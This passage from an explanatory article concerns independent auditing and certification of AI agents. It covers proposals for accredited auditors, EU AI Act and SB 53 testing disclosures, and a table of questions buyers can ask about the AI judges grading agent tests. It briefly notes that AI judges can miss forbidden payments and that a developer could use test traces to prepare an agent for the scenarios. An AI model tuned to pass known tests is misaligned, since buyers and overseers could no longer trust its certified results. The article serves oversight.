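- **Assign auditors independently.** In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, paid for by fees from companies that opt in. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, unless they stayed out of the scheme.
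- **License private verifiers.** Under a related family of proposals, governments would set safety outcomes and license private organizations to certify developers against them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still pick their own verifier, and favors compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment of risk.
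- **Make outside audits a norm.** Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has founded a nonprofit that calls for independent audits of the most advanced models. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they more or less write their own rules.

These proposals mainly concern developers of powerful AI models, but the same arrangements could apply to agents. The case for compulsory insurance supports AIUC's point about incentives but not its combination of roles, because an insurer can have money at risk without writing the standard or issuing the certificate. Independence also doesn't make an AI judge more accurate, so an accredited auditor with no stake in the result could still use one that misses forbidden payments, unless accreditation requires auditors to measure and publish their judges' error rates.

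### What the law requires

Current law requires some disclosure about testing, but mainly from companies that provide AI systems and often only to authorities. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must document their testing procedures and metrics and keep signed test reports for regulators. Their instructions to business users must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

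These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a buyer should confirm which of them apply on the date of a certificate. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods and results. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of such models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These last two requirements do not cover a test of a company's customer-service agent.

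None of these provisions requires a certifier to explain why a judge passed or failed a particular run. The AI Act's general transparency rules include a much narrower duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. A person refused a loan could use this right to ask what part the AI system played in the refusal, but not to learn why an evaluator had passed the lending agent.

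Private standards do little to give buyers details about the AI judge behind a certificate. AIUC's submission lists documentation of system transparency (requirement E017) as optional. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, certifies a company's management system, not the behavior of a particular agent. Bousetouane's format links its claims to 165 controls from frameworks that include the AI Act, but marks every link as provisional until lawyers review it. Buyers who want details about a judge will usually have to ask for them, preferably before signing a contract.

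### What to request

Zeltser advises buyers to ask first which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and then to ask for the latest quarterly retest. If an AI judge graded any of the tests, the answers to these further requests would show how far to trust its verdicts.

| Request | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Judge version | The dated model name, the full prompt and settings, and whether the agent runs on a related model |
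| Rubric | The exact wording, how many criteria the judge received per call, and how the tester settled ambiguous rules |
| Error rates by type | False passes as a share of bad runs and false fails as a share of good ones, with the number of labeled runs of each kind, for this version of the agent |
| Number of repeats | How many times the judge graded each trace, how the tester combined the verdicts, and how often they split |
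| Disputed cases | How often people disagreed with the judge or with each other, who made the final decision, and who can ask for a new one |
| Access to traces | The failed runs and a random sample of the passed ones |

A certifier may have good reasons to keep some traces private. The traces can contain customers' data, and a developer could use them to prepare the agent for the test scenarios. The certifier could remove personal details, let the buyer read traces under a confidentiality agreement, or release only traces from scenarios it no longer uses.

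A buyer can find a serious problem with the judge by reading a small sample of traces. If 10% of the passed runs contain a failure, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample would take about five hours at ten minutes per trace. Checking the payment records would also help.
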